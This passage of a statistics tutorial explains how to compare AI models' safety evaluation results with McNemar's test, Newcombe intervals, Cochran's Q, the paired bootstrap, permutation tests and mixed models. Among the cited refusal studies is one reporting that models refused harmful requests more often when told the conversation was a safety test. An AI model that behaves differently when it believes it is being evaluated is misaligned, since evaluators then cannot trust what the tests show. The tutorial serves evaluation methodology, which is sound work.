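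Their scenarios stop at 100 pairs, whereas a safety evaluation may use 5,000 prompts and still find only 12 discordant pairs. That is a small sample for this test, because the p-values depend only on the discordant pairs and the extra prompts do not make the chi-square approximation any better.

Mid-p is therefore a sensible default for safety comparisons. The exact version is reasonable when a false alarm would have serious consequences or critics may dispute the result, as long as the evaluator accepts that it will miss more real differences. There is little reason to choose the continuity-corrected version, which is about as cautious as the exact one but lacks its guarantee on the false alarm rate. Many researchers may use it unintentionally because it is the default in the statistical language R. Evaluators should choose a version before seeing the results, since picking whichever one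 gives p < 0.05 defeats the purpose of the threshold.

The choice of version matters most near that threshold. *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals* (Fay, 2020) gives an invented example with a split of 9 to 2. The chi-square version gives p = 0.035, the exact version 0.065 and the continuity-corrected version 0.070. The mid-p value would be 0.039. The versions can also disagree in larger samples. Fagerland and colleagues cite a trial with 161 cancer patients and a split of 16 to 6, where p was 0.033 with the chi-square version and 0.053 with the exact one.

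### The fewest changed prompts that can be significant

A set of k discordant pairs gives the strongest evidence of a difference when all of them favor the same model. This happens, for example, when a new model fixes k of the old model's failures and introduces no new ones.

- The chi-square statistic is k²/k, which is simply k. It must exceed 3.84 for p to fall below 0.05, so the minimum is four prompts (p = 0.046).
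- The exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, the chance that k tosses all land the same way. Five prompts give 0.063 and six give 0.031, so the minimum is six.
- The mid-p value is half the exact one, or (1/2)ᵏ. Four prompts give 0.063 and five give 0.031, so the minimum is five.

The continuity-corrected version also needs six discordant pairs. The chi-square version needs only four because its approximation is poor. With exactly four discordant pairs, all four will point in the same direction one time in eight when the models are equally safe, yet the test gives a p-value of 0.046.

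The requirement rises quickly when the new model introduces failures as well as fixing them:

| New failures introduced | Fixes needed: chi-square | Fixes needed: mid-p | Fixes needed: exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 15 | 16 | 17 |

Readers can use these minimums to rule out significance for some published differences without seeing prompt-level results. For a given net difference, the p-value is smallest when every discordant prompt favors the same model. So if two models' totals differ by three prompts or fewer, no version of the test can find a significant difference, whatever the discordance rate. The exact version can't find one if the totals differ by five or fewer. A difference of six prompts is 6 percentage points on a 100-prompt set but only 1.5 points on a 400-prompt set. Reaching the minimum doesn't establish significance,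 because the models may also have disagreed in both directions on many other prompts, which would raise the p-value.

### Reporting the size of the difference

A p-value combines the size of a difference with the amount of evidence for it, and McNemar's p-value does not depend on the total number of prompts. A split of 18 to 6 gives the same p-value in a set of 400 prompts as in a set of 40,000, although the net change is 3 percentage points in the first case and only 0.03 points in the second, a change few users would notice. If an evaluator collected ten times as much data as in the first case and found a split of 180 to 60 on 4,000 prompts, the difference would still be 3 points, but the p-value would fall from 0.014 to far less than one in a billion.

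The p-value can also cross 0.05 when the difference hardly changes. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, tested whether attaching an irrelevant image to a harmless request makes a model more likely to refuse it. When they attached a line drawing, Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate rose by 10 percentage points in one experiment (p = 0.021) and by 9 in another (p = 0.064). With 100 prompts, those p-values would correspond to splits of 13 to 3 and 14 to 5.

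The most useful figure to report with the p-value is the difference between the two rates, with a confidence interval. The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, works badly when there are few discordant pairs. When there are none, its width is zero. For example, if both models answered all 400 prompts safely, the interval would run from 0 to 0, as if the evaluation had proved that their rates were identical.

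*Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions* (Newcombe, 1998) compared ten methods and found a simple one that avoids this problem. The method first calculates a separate interval for each model's rate, using a formula Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Wilson's intervals stay between 0% and 100%, and they extend further on the side nearer 50%. In the 400-prompt example, they are 7.4% to 13.3% for the old model and 4.9% to 9.9% for the new one.

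Newcombe's method then combines the distances between each rate and its limits. Let L₁ and U₁ be the distances below and above the old model's rate, L₂ and U₂ those for the new model, and D the difference between the rates:

lower limit = D − √(L₁² − 2 × φ × L₁ × U₂ + U₂²)

upper limit = D + √(U₁² − 2 × φ × U₁ × L₂ + L₂²)

Here φ is the item-level correlation, with a small correction when it is positive. The correction subtracts n/2 from the correlation's numerator, ad − bc, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. In the numerator, a is the number of prompts that both models answer harmfully and d the number that both answer safely. In the example, the correction lowers the correlation from 0.63 to 0.61, and Newcombe's interval for the 3-point difference is 0.6 to 5.6 points. The usual interval is almost the same, 0.6 to 5.4, because 24 discordant pairs are enough for it to work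 reasonably well. If neither model had given any harmful answers, Newcombe's interval would extend about 1 point either side of zero.

Newcombe checked the methods on 9,100 combinations of rates and sample sizes, with between 10 and 100 pairs. The usual 95% interval contained the true difference only 85% of the time on average. The method above averaged 97% and never fell below 90%. He also tried samples of 1,000 to 100,000 pairs with few discordant ones, which is closer to a large safety evaluation. In the worst of these, the usual interval contained the true difference only 40% of the time.

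Another measure of size is the ratio of discordant pairs, b/c, which is 18/6 = 3 in the example. Fay describes a confidence interval for this ratio that matches the exact test, so it excludes 1 whenever the exact p-value is below 0.05. Here the interval runs from 1.1 to 9.2. The old model's rate of harmful answers is only 1.4 times the new model's, so a ratio of 3 does not mean that the old model is three times as likely to give one. If switching from the new model to the old one multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by the same factor on every prompt, b/c estimates that factor. The ratio has no finite value when c is zero, and like the p-value it does not depend on the total number of prompts, so it can't replace the difference between the rates.

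Evaluators can report b and c alongside the number of prompts so that readers can calculate every version of the test. If they also report the two rates, readers can calculate Newcombe's interval. With only the two rates, the chi-square p-value in the 400-prompt example could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.15.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports such results compactly. In one comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed items with one prompt and 18 of 20 with another. The same table row gives the discordant counts (+4 and −1), the difference (0.15), its interval (−0.07 to 0.37) and the p-value (0.38). Readers can check the p-value by hand, because five fair coin tosses split 4 to 1 or more unevenly with probability 12/32, or 0.375. The interval shows that 20 items are too few to rule out either a small decline or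 a large improvement.

### Comparing three or more versions

Developers often want to compare several versions at once. Cochran's Q extends the chi-square version of McNemar's test to this case. Its null hypothesis is that all the versions have the same underlying rate of harmful answers. For k versions, let C be the number of harmful answers from each version, T the total from all of them, and R the number of versions that answered a given prompt harmfully:

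Q = (k − 1) × [k × ΣC² − T²] / Σ[R × (k − R)]

The numerator sums over versions, and the denominator sums over prompts. A prompt on which every version failed, or none did, adds nothing to the denominator, just as pairs that agree drop out of McNemar's test. With two versions, the formula reduces to (b − c)²/(b + c).

Suppose the developer in the 400-prompt example tests a third version, which gives 26 harmful answers, compared with 40 and 28 from the first two. The three versions disagree on 33 prompts, and each of these adds 2 to the denominator, for a total of 66. The numerator is 2 × (3 × 3,060 − 94²) = 688, so Q is 10.4. The chi-square distribution with k − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom then gives p = 0.005.

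The result is evidence that the versions are not all equally safe. To find which ones differ, the developer can run McNemar's test on each pair. Suppose the first and third versions split 18 to 4 (mid-p = 0.003), and the second and third split 11 to 9 (mid-p = 0.66). The mid-p value for the first and second is 0.015.

Running several tests makes it more likely that at least one will be significant by chance. The Holm correction compensates by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that, and so on. If a corrected value would be lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. The three p-values become 0.008, 0.03 and 0.66. The first version is still significantly worse than both later versions, but the difference between the second and third is not significant.

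### How refusal studies use the tests

Several refusal studies from 2026 use McNemar's test, mostly to compare two conditions of one model. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gave each model 100 prompts in both English and Somali, and applied the exact version of the test to the prompts that the model refused in only one language. With 100 prompts, a gap of less than 6 percentage points between the two refusal rates could not have been significant.

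*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) compared each model's answers with and without a prefix that invoked legal authority. It used the exact McNemar test with the Holm correction and released both discordant counts and their ratio for every test. On OR-Bench, refusals rose significantly for Llama, Apertus and Gemma with both authority prefixes in all three languages tested.

Zhang and colleagues also used the exact version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12 of 100 borderline but harmless prompts sent as plain text, and 63 when the researchers attached a blank image. To check whether the longer input was responsible, they compared a blank image with filler text of about the same length on another model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It refused 33 prompts only with the image and one only with the filler (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹). Compared with no filler, the longest filler text changed eight responses in each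 direction (p = 1), so the overall refusal rate stayed the same despite 16 changes.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* placed one of five notes before each request, ranging from an ordinary instruction to a statement that the conversation was a safety test. It used Cochran's Q to compare all five notes and McNemar's test to compare chosen pairs, separately for each of four models in six languages. Telling a model that it was being tested raised its refusals of harmful requests in all 24 model-language combinations, and the increase was significant in 23.

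The same calculations apply when comparing different models on the same prompts, but researchers do not always use them. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) gave each model 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in how they described the victim's relationship, and used McNemar's test to compare the two wordings within a model. To compare refusals across six models, it used an ordinary chi-square test, which ignores any pairing. If the six models answered the same prompts, Cochran's Q would have been the appropriate test. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) used McNemar's test to compare different models on the same questions, but it measured their performance as therapists rather than their refusals.

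## When is the paired bootstrap a better choice?

McNemar's test needs a yes-or-no label for every answer. Evaluators often have other measures, such as a harm score from 1 to 10, an average over several answers, or one figure that combines results on harmful and benign prompts. The paired bootstrap can compare two models on any of these. It repeatedly draws new sets of prompts from the evaluator's existing set to estimate how much a result would vary between sets.

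### The procedure

1. Draw a prompt at random from the set and record both models' results on it.
2. Put the prompt back and draw again, until the new sample (a *resample*) is as large as the original set.
3. Calculate the difference between the models on the resample.
4. Repeat the first three steps thousands of times.
5. Sort the differences and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% *percentile interval*.

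The standard deviation of all these differences is the bootstrap standard error.

In the 400-prompt example, the old model alone failed on 18 prompts and the new model alone on 6. One resample might contain 21 prompts that only the old model failed and 5 that only the new model failed, a difference of 16 prompts, or 4 percentage points. Another might contain 14 and 8, a difference of 1.5 points. Over thousands of resamples, the differences average 3 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. The percentile interval runs from about 0.75 to 5.5 points, close to the 0.6 to 5.4 that the formula gave.

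Each time a prompt is drawn, both models' results on it must be kept together. If the evaluator draws separate sets of prompts for the old and new models, the calculation discards the pairing, the standard error rises to the unpaired 1.97 points, and the interval includes zero. Wang shows the same effect on the two SWE-bench Verified training runs mentioned earlier. Separate resampling showed no meaningful difference between them, while paired resampling put the difference at 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive training checkpoints raised that to 3.5.

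For yes-or-no labels, the bootstrap only simulates the variance that the paired formula calculates directly. Wang proves this by treating each resample as random draws of wins, losses and ties, whose variance is the expression already given for discordant pairs. With many discordant pairs, the bootstrap also gives nearly the same p-value as McNemar's test. In the example, about 0.7% of resamples show no improvement or a decline. Doubling that for a two-sided test gives 0.015, compared with 0.014 from the chi-square version of McNemar's test.

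### What it can measure

With graded scores, the evaluator can use the paired bootstrap directly, by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt and resampling the differences. McNemar's test would first need a cut-off to sort answers into harmful and harmless. If scores of 3 or more out of 5 counted as harmful, a fall from 5 to 3 would not register, but a smaller fall from 3 to 2 would. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, compare versions of a model using judges that score each answer from 1 to 10. They point out that if two versions give an identical answer to a prompt, its score cancels out, so the answer doesn't need to be judged. The prompt stays in the sample with a difference of zero.

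When each model answers a prompt several times, the evaluator averages each model's scores on that prompt, then resamples whole prompts. *Concise-9B* (2026), which reports on shortening a reasoning model's thinking, does this for problems that each system attempted with two random seeds, using 10,000 resamples for its 95% intervals. Two runs of the bootstrap can give slightly different limits, so *Concise-9B* derives the bootstrap's random seed from the data, which ensures that the same comparison always gets the same interval. If some prompts are paraphrases of each other, the evaluator has to resample whole clusters of paraphrases.

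The same method works for ratios. The new model's rate of harmful answers is 0.7 times the old model's (28/40). Recalculating that ratio in every resample gives an interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. A ratio becomes unstable when failures are rare, because the old model may have no failures in some resamples, which would mean dividing by zero.

When a score combines results from harmful and benign prompts, the bootstrap should resample the two sets separately if their sizes were fixed by design. Suppose the developer also sends 200 benign prompts. The new model wrongly refuses 5 that the old one answers, and the old model wrongly refuses 1 that the new one answers. The developer scores each model by its rate of correct refusals minus its rate of wrong refusals, counting every safe answer to a harmful prompt as a refusal for simplicity. Each resample then contains 400 harmful prompts and 200 benign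 ones. Correct refusals rise by 3 points and wrong refusals by 2, so the score rises by 1 point, with an interval of about −2.4 to 4.4. This improvement is not significant, although the improvement on harmful prompts alone was.

*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) applies the method to a more complicated quantity, the change in disparities between groups after a model update. It resamples the paired table of predictions, again 10,000 times, and calculates both models' rates from each resample.

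Researchers in language processing adopted the paired bootstrap for similar reasons. Philipp Koehn proposed it for machine translation in 2004. The field's standard score, BLEU, is calculated over a whole test set rather than averaged over sentences, so the usual formulas do not apply. In 2012 Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, David Burkett and Dan Klein used the method on several language tasks to study how large a gain must be to be significant. Even so, a 2018 survey by Rotem Dror and colleagues found that papers in two leading venues routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests, according to Chandrahas (2026) in *evalci*.

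### The paired permutation test

A bootstrap interval estimates the size of a difference. To test the null hypothesis directly, an evaluator can use the paired permutation test, which simulates the differences that chance would produce if the two models were interchangeable on every prompt. The test swaps the two models' results on a random selection of prompts, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these differences that are at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

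Suppose four prompts have graded harm scores, and the differences between the old model's score and the new model's (old minus new) are 3, 2, 1 and −1, which total 5. Swapping the models on a prompt reverses the sign of its difference, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of signs. Six of them give a total of at least 5 or at most −5, so the p-value is 6/16, or 0.375.

For yes-or-no labels, the permutation test is the exact version of McNemar's test, so it gives the same p-value of 0.023 for the 400-prompt example. The permutation test also works for ratios and combined scores, as long as the evaluator swaps all of a prompt's results between the two models together.

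Large sets have too many patterns to list, so software samples them at random. Chandrahas notes that this limits how small a p-value can be. With 10,000 random patterns, the smallest possible value is about 0.0001.

### When few prompts change

Suppose that, on a set of 400 prompts, the new model fixes four of the old model's failures and introduces no new ones, so the rate of harmful answers falls by 1 point. A bootstrap resample shows no improvement only if it contains none of those four prompts, which happens with probability (396/400)⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. Because that is below 2.5%, the 95% percentile interval excludes zero. It runs from 0.25 to 2 points, even though the exact McNemar p-value is 0.125.

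The bootstrap draws its resamples from the observed prompts, which stand in for the population they came from. No prompt in this set got worse, so no resample can favor the old model. But even if new failures were as common as fixes, a set with four discordant pairs would contain no new failures one time in sixteen.

A larger prompt set would not help. With four fixes in 4,000 prompts, a resample still has about a 1.8% chance of including none of them. With three fixes, the chance is about 5%, and the interval reaches zero. If the new model also introduces one failure, the interval excludes zero only with at least seven fixes. The chi-square version of McNemar's test has the same minimums of four and seven.

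If both models have the same outcome on every prompt, the percentile interval has zero width, as does the usual interval. But even if the models disagreed on 0.75% of prompts of this kind, a set of 400 would contain no discordant pairs about 5% of the time.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar weakness when estimating a single rate. The percentile bootstrap's intervals contained the true value too rarely, particularly for rates near 100%. Adding one invented success and one invented failure before resampling raised coverage to at least 95% in all the cases it presented. The equivalent for a paired comparison is to add one discordant pair in each direction. If four items changed, all in the same direction, this moves the interval's lower limit to zero. If none changed, the interval extends about 0.75 points either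 side of zero. The evidence for this correction comes from single rates, so it is a sensible option for paired comparisons but not an established method.

### Is the bootstrap needed at all?

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the quantity being estimated is complicated. His reason is that, by the central limit theorem, averages over many independent prompts are approximately normally distributed, which justifies the usual normal interval. Wang considers this interval reasonable above about 100 questions.

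Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that normal intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), are misleading on sets smaller than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. For one model's rate, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. In paired comparisons on small sets, both normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true difference too rarely. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true F1 score too rarely. In safety testing, this score could balance the share of refusals that were correct against the share of harmful prompts refused.

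So neither side recommends the bootstrap as a fix for small samples. Based on separate simulations, Arawjo (2026) also warns against bootstrap intervals on sets of fewer than 100 items in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals instead. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each value is before the results are known, and updates it with the data. In the prior for their paired method, every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely for each model, and a positive correlation between the models is more likely than a negative one. The method also gives the probability that one model is better than the other, which a p-value does not.

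The case against the normal interval is weaker if you only want to know whether two models differ. When the simulated models had equal true rates, the normal and Bayesian intervals performed very similarly, so the normal interval should not produce many more false alarms than the Bayesian one. The Bayesian interval did better when the true rates differed.

The example with four changes is a useful test of both positions, because 400 prompts is above the thresholds that either side mentions. Assume that the old model failed on only those four prompts and the new model on none:

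| Method | 95% interval for the difference (points) | Excludes zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.25 to 2.0 | Yes |
| Normal approximation | 0.02 to 1.98 | Yes |
| Newcombe's method | −0.1 to 2.5 | No |
| Bayesian, one added to each cell | −0.06 to 2.3 | No |
| Bayesian, one-half added to each cell | 0.1 to 2.3 | Yes |

The Bayesian rows use a simpler model than the paired method of Bowyer and colleagues. The simpler model adds a small number, which sets the prior, to each of the four cells of the paired table and draws plausible rates from the result. Bowyer and colleagues use this model for F1 scores and add one, while *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* adds one-half. The probability that the new model is actually worse is 3.1% with one added and 1.5% with one-half added. There is so little data that the choice of prior determines whether this probability falls below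 2.5%, the level at which a 95% interval excludes zero.

In this example, the code that Bowyer and colleagues published for the paired method would draw too few plausible samples to give a usable interval. It draws 10,000 combinations of rates from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data. The plausible combinations have rates below about 3% for the old model and 1% for the new one, and only about three of the 10,000 draws would fall in that range. Arawjo reports that a Bayesian method for small paired yes-or-no evaluations deteriorates beyond about 125 items, possibly for the same reason. Drawing far more samples would help, as would using the simpler model above.

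Miller is right about the original example, where all the methods agree closely because there are 24 discordant pairs. The normal approximation can fail, as Bowyer and colleagues say, but whether it does depends more on the number of discordant pairs than on the number of prompts, as with McNemar's test.

The failure is also milder than the contrast between 1.8% and 0.125 suggests, because the number of discordant pairs would vary from one set of prompts to the next. If two equally safe models averaged four discordant pairs per set, the bootstrap interval would wrongly exclude zero in about 4% of sets, because most sets would have too few discordant pairs or too even a split. That overall false-positive rate is acceptable, but a four-to-zero split is still weak evidence, and an interval that excludes zero makes it look stronger.

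For yes-or-no labels, the mid-p version of McNemar's test and Newcombe's interval are better than the bootstrap. The bootstrap is most useful for graded scores, averages and combined measures, if a reasonable number of prompts contribute to the difference. If three or four prompts account for nearly all of the difference, resampling will understate the uncertainty in those measures too.

### Software

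*evalci* is a free Python library for these comparisons. It takes a table with one row per result, giving the prompt, the model and the score. A single command then runs a paired permutation test, McNemar's test or a bootstrap test. The bootstrap test shifts the differences so that they average zero, to match the null hypothesis, and then counts how often a resample is as extreme as the observed result. In the 400-prompt example, this would give a p-value of about 0.018. Other commands correct for multiple comparisons and resample whole clusters.

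Chandrahas checked the library's McNemar results against an established statistics package, and its permutation test against a complete list of sign patterns for small sets. Chandrahas checked the bootstrap intervals less strictly, by counting how often they contained the true value in 200 simulated trials. That is too few trials to reliably distinguish 95% coverage from the 92.5% that Bowyer and colleagues found for normal intervals.

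The library uses the exact version of McNemar's test below 25 discordant pairs and the continuity-corrected version otherwise, so it always uses one of the two most conservative versions. It also returns a bootstrap interval with every paired test. If there are only four discordant pairs, all in the same direction, a user who chose McNemar's test would see a p-value of 0.125 next to an interval that excludes zero. The p-value is the safer guide in that case.

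## What if each prompt is asked several times, or prompts are related?

The tests described so far assume that every prompt contributes one independent result. Many evaluations break that assumption, for example by repeating each prompt five times to reduce noise in the answers, or by including paraphrases and translations of the same request. A model that has given one harmful answer to a prompt is more likely than usual to give another, so five answers to one prompt carry less information than answers to five unrelated prompts. Counting every answer as if it came from a new prompt makes the standard error too small.

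### The inflation factor

Let K be the number of answers per prompt and ρ (rho) the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. The variance of a sum of K results is K times the variance of one result, plus a covariance for each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs. Each covariance is ρ times the variance of one result. So the true variance of a model's rate is larger than the variance calculated from independent answers by this factor:

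inflation factor = 1 + (K − 1) × ρ

Suppose the old model in the 400-prompt example answers each prompt five times, 10% of the 2,000 answers are harmful, and ρ is 0.5. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.09/2000), or 0.67 percentage points. The inflation factor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the correct standard error is 0.67 × √3, or 1.16 points. The 2,000 answers give about the same precision as 667 answers to separate prompts. One answer per prompt would give a standard error of 1.5 points, so repetition helps, but at this correlation it can't make 400 prompts more precise than 800 prompts answered once each.

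In a paired comparison, the relevant correlation, ρ, is between differences on the same prompt. If the evaluator pairs each of the old model's answers with one of the new model's answers to the same prompt, ρ is the share of a single difference's variance that comes from real variation between prompts rather than from answer noise. In the example, the variance of a single difference is 0.0591. If a fifth of that came from variation between prompts, the inflation factor for five answers per prompt would be 1.8, and the standard error of the 3-point difference would be 0.73 points. Treating the 2,000 pairs as independent would give 0.54 points.

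This correction for repeated answers is unnecessary if the claim is only about these 400 prompts, because the only variation then comes from randomness in the models' answers.

### How much answers vary

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models and collected 20 answers per prompt from each, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choice of words) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A single answer's label matched the most common of the 20 labels 92.4% of the time. The most common of the five labels at a single temperature matched it 97.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 94.2% at temperature 1.

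When each prompt is asked only once, some prompts that a model usually refuses will get a compliant answer, and some that it usually complies with will get a refusal. These errors partly cancel, so the 92.4% does not mean that a refusal rate based on single answers is wrong by 7.6 points. The three-way labels also make the answers look less stable. On average, 24.9% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers, but this fell to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

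Unstable answers were concentrated on ambiguous requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 16 of 20 answers had the same label on 89% of the 112 copyright prompts and on none of the 15 self-harm prompts. All four models were small (7 to 12 billion parameters) and released in 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages may be quite different for current commercial models.

Larsen does not report ρ, but the published figures give a rough lower limit. With partial compliance counted as compliance, an average of 3.2% of a prompt's answers disagreed with its majority label. The models refused about 83% of the time overall, so variation among answers to the same prompt can account for at most about a quarter of the total variance, and ρ must be at least about 0.75. If ρ is 0.75, asking 876 prompts five times each measures a refusal rate about as precisely as asking 1,095 prompts once. Repetition can help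 more in a paired comparison, because pairing removes much of the variation between prompts but none of the variation among answers to the same prompt.

### Averaging and clustering

The simplest way to handle repeated answers is to average each model's results on a prompt, subtract one average from the other, and treat the 400 differences as the data. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by √400. There is no need to estimate ρ separately, because the spread of the differences already reflects both the variation between prompts and the remaining noise. Miller recommends calculating standard errors from prompt-level averages and warns against pooling all the answers. In his example with evenly spread probabilities, two answers per question cut the variance of one model's score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers cuts it by more than two-thirds.

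For related prompts, evaluators can use a *cluster-robust standard error*. They subtract the average difference from each prompt's difference, add up the results within each prompt cluster, square each cluster's total, and add the squares:

clustered standard error = √(sum of squared cluster totals) / n

If the differences between the models tend to move together within a cluster of prompts, they add up before the formula squares their sum, so the standard error is larger. The formula gives roughly the ordinary paired standard error when the differences are unrelated.

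Suppose the 400 prompts are really 100 requests, each phrased in four ways. The new model still fixes 18 failures and introduces 6, but the fixes all come from five requests (4, 4, 4, 4 and 2 phrasings) and the new failures from two (4 and 2). Clustering by request raises the standard error from 1.22 points to 2.33, and the 95% interval for the 3-point improvement now runs from −1.6 to 7.6. If we count whole requests instead, five improved and two got worse, and seven fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 45% of the time. With only seven requests changing, the clustered formula is itself approximate.

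Real evaluations can show effects this large. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions translated into ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large, equivalent to a ρ of about 0.28. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large.

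A bootstrap has to resample whole clusters, and a permutation test has to swap the two models' results for a whole cluster at once. If an evaluation has several levels, such as five answers to each of four phrasings, clustering by the original request accounts for both the repeated answers and the related phrasings.

### What a majority vote discards

Some evaluators reduce repeated answers to one label per prompt by taking the most common. This makes McNemar's test easy to apply, but it discards how often each model failed. With five answers per prompt, a drop from five harmful answers to three leaves the label unchanged, while a drop from three to two changes it and counts as much as a drop from five to zero.

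A majority vote can hide almost all the failures of a model that fails occasionally on many prompts. Suppose the old model has a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer on every prompt and the new model has a 5% chance. With five answers to each of 400 prompts, the old model would give about 200 harmful answers and the new one about 100. But a prompt is labeled harmful only if at least three of its five answers are harmful, which would happen on only three or four prompts with the old model and probably none with the new one. Averaging the answers would show the improvement clearly, while the majority labels would leave too few discordant pairs for a test.

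The majority label is also a poor measure of the risk from people who keep trying. Larsen estimated that, across the 454 combinations of a model and a prompt with at least one fully compliant answer, the median number of attempts needed to get one was two. To measure that risk, an evaluator could instead label a prompt harmful if any of the K answers is harmful. Both models must then have the same K, because more attempts give more chances to fail.

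### A mixed model for repeated answers

Averaging is enough to compare two models' overall rates. A mixed model is useful when the evaluator also wants to know how much the difference varies between prompts, or when some prompts have more answers than others. *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, a 2025 talk, accepts Miller's formulas as correct but criticises them as too narrow, and recommends established regression models. Keller and colleagues use generalised linear mixed models to estimate each question's difficulty and to divide the variance among its sources.

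For harmful and safe labels, the usual choice is a logistic mixed model. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because adding to a log-odds can never push a probability below 0 or above 1:

log-odds of a harmful answer = β₀ + β₁ × old + uᵢ + vᵢⱼ

- β₀ is the log-odds for the new model on a typical prompt.
- β₁ is the model effect. The variable "old" is 1 for the old model and 0 for the new one, so β₁ is how much higher the old model's log-odds are. Raising e to the power β₁ gives an odds ratio.
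- uᵢ is the random intercept for prompt i. It is positive for prompts that tend to draw harmful answers from both models and negative for those that rarely do.
- vᵢⱼ is the random model-by-prompt effect, with a separate value for each combination of prompt i and model j. It allows the new model to be much safer on some prompts and less safe on others.

The u and v terms are called "random" because the analysis treats them as draws from normal distributions centred on zero and estimates their widths. The formula needs no separate term for answer noise because it gives a probability, and each answer is a random outcome with that probability.

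Without v, the statistical model assumes that changing versions multiplies the odds by the same factor on every prompt. It therefore treats every repeated answer as new evidence about that factor, and the interval keeps shrinking as answers accumulate. Suppose there are ten prompts with 1,000 answers each, and the new version is much safer on six prompts and much less safe on four. The interval around the average effect would be very narrow, even though another ten prompts could easily reverse the result. With v, the interval stays wide enough to reflect that there are only ten prompts, however many answers each one gets.

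One answer per prompt from each model isn't enough to estimate the spread of v. The data reduce to the paired table, which has four cells and a fixed total, so only three numbers are free to vary, and estimating β₀, β₁ and the spread of u already uses all three. If the answer to a prompt changes from harmful to safe, the models may really differ on that prompt, or the second model may have given a safe answer by chance. We can't tell which from one answer each. Leaving v out is harmless here because each prompt contributes only one pair.

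### Harm categories and judges

Evaluators can add harm category as an ordinary term, which lets prompts about weapons have a higher baseline than prompts about drugs. They can also add an interaction between category and model, which lets the difference between versions vary by category. This would detect the case described earlier, where 12 fixes on drug prompts cancelled 12 new failures on weapons prompts. The estimated interaction will be very imprecise if each category has only a handful of prompts.

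Judges need similar treatment if several label the same answers. Larsen had two models label the same 35,040 answers. Llama 3.1 70B called 86.9% of them refusals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku called 80.3% refusals. A judge term accounts for this overall difference in strictness. An interaction between judge and model shows whether a judge is stricter with one of the models being compared, which would bias the comparison.

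When two judges label the same answer, their labels are not independent, so the statistical model also needs a random effect for each answer. Otherwise, adding a second judge would appear to double the evidence. With only two or three judges, it makes more sense to estimate each one's strictness separately than to treat them as a random sample of all possible judges.

### Odds ratios within prompts and overall

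The mixed model's odds ratio is *conditional*, which means that it compares the two versions on the same prompt. For the 400-prompt example with one answer per prompt, fitting the model without v gives 18/6 = 3.0, the ratio of discordant pairs. The *marginal* odds ratio compares the overall rates:

(40/360) / (28/372) = 1.48

Both figures describe the same table. They differ because prompts vary widely in how often they draw harmful answers, and averaging the failure rates before calculating odds gives a different result from comparing the odds on each prompt. Suppose the new model fails 50% of the time on half the prompts and 1% of the time on the rest, and the old model's odds of failing are three times as high on every prompt. The old model's failure rates are then 75% and 2.9%. The average failure rates are 25.5% for the new model and 39.0% for the old one, which gives an odds ratio of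 only 1.87, although the ratio on every prompt is 3.

The gap between the conditional and marginal odds ratios can be much larger in real data. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Gemma 3 27B refused 25 harmful Hindi prompts only when a note announced a safety test, and 2 only when the note was an ordinary instruction, so the conditional odds ratio is 12.5. The overall refusal rates were 91.5% with the safety-test note and 79.9% with the ordinary one, which give a marginal odds ratio of about 2.7. Someone who saw these ratios in separate reports might think the reports disagreed.

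The marginal figure is more relevant to how many harmful answers a change of version would prevent across a set of prompts, while the conditional figure describes the change on individual prompts. A mixed model can also produce the marginal figure if the evaluator averages each version's predicted probabilities over the estimated distribution of prompts and compares the averages.

*Generalised estimating equations* (GEE) estimate the marginal odds ratio directly. The method fits a regression to the average rates, using an assumed pattern of correlation within each cluster. It calculates standard errors from the observed variation between clusters, so they remain valid in large samples even if the assumed pattern is wrong. For the 400-prompt example, GEE gives an odds ratio of 1.48, with a 95% interval of 1.08 to 2.02 and p = 0.014, the same p-value as the chi-square version of McNemar's test.

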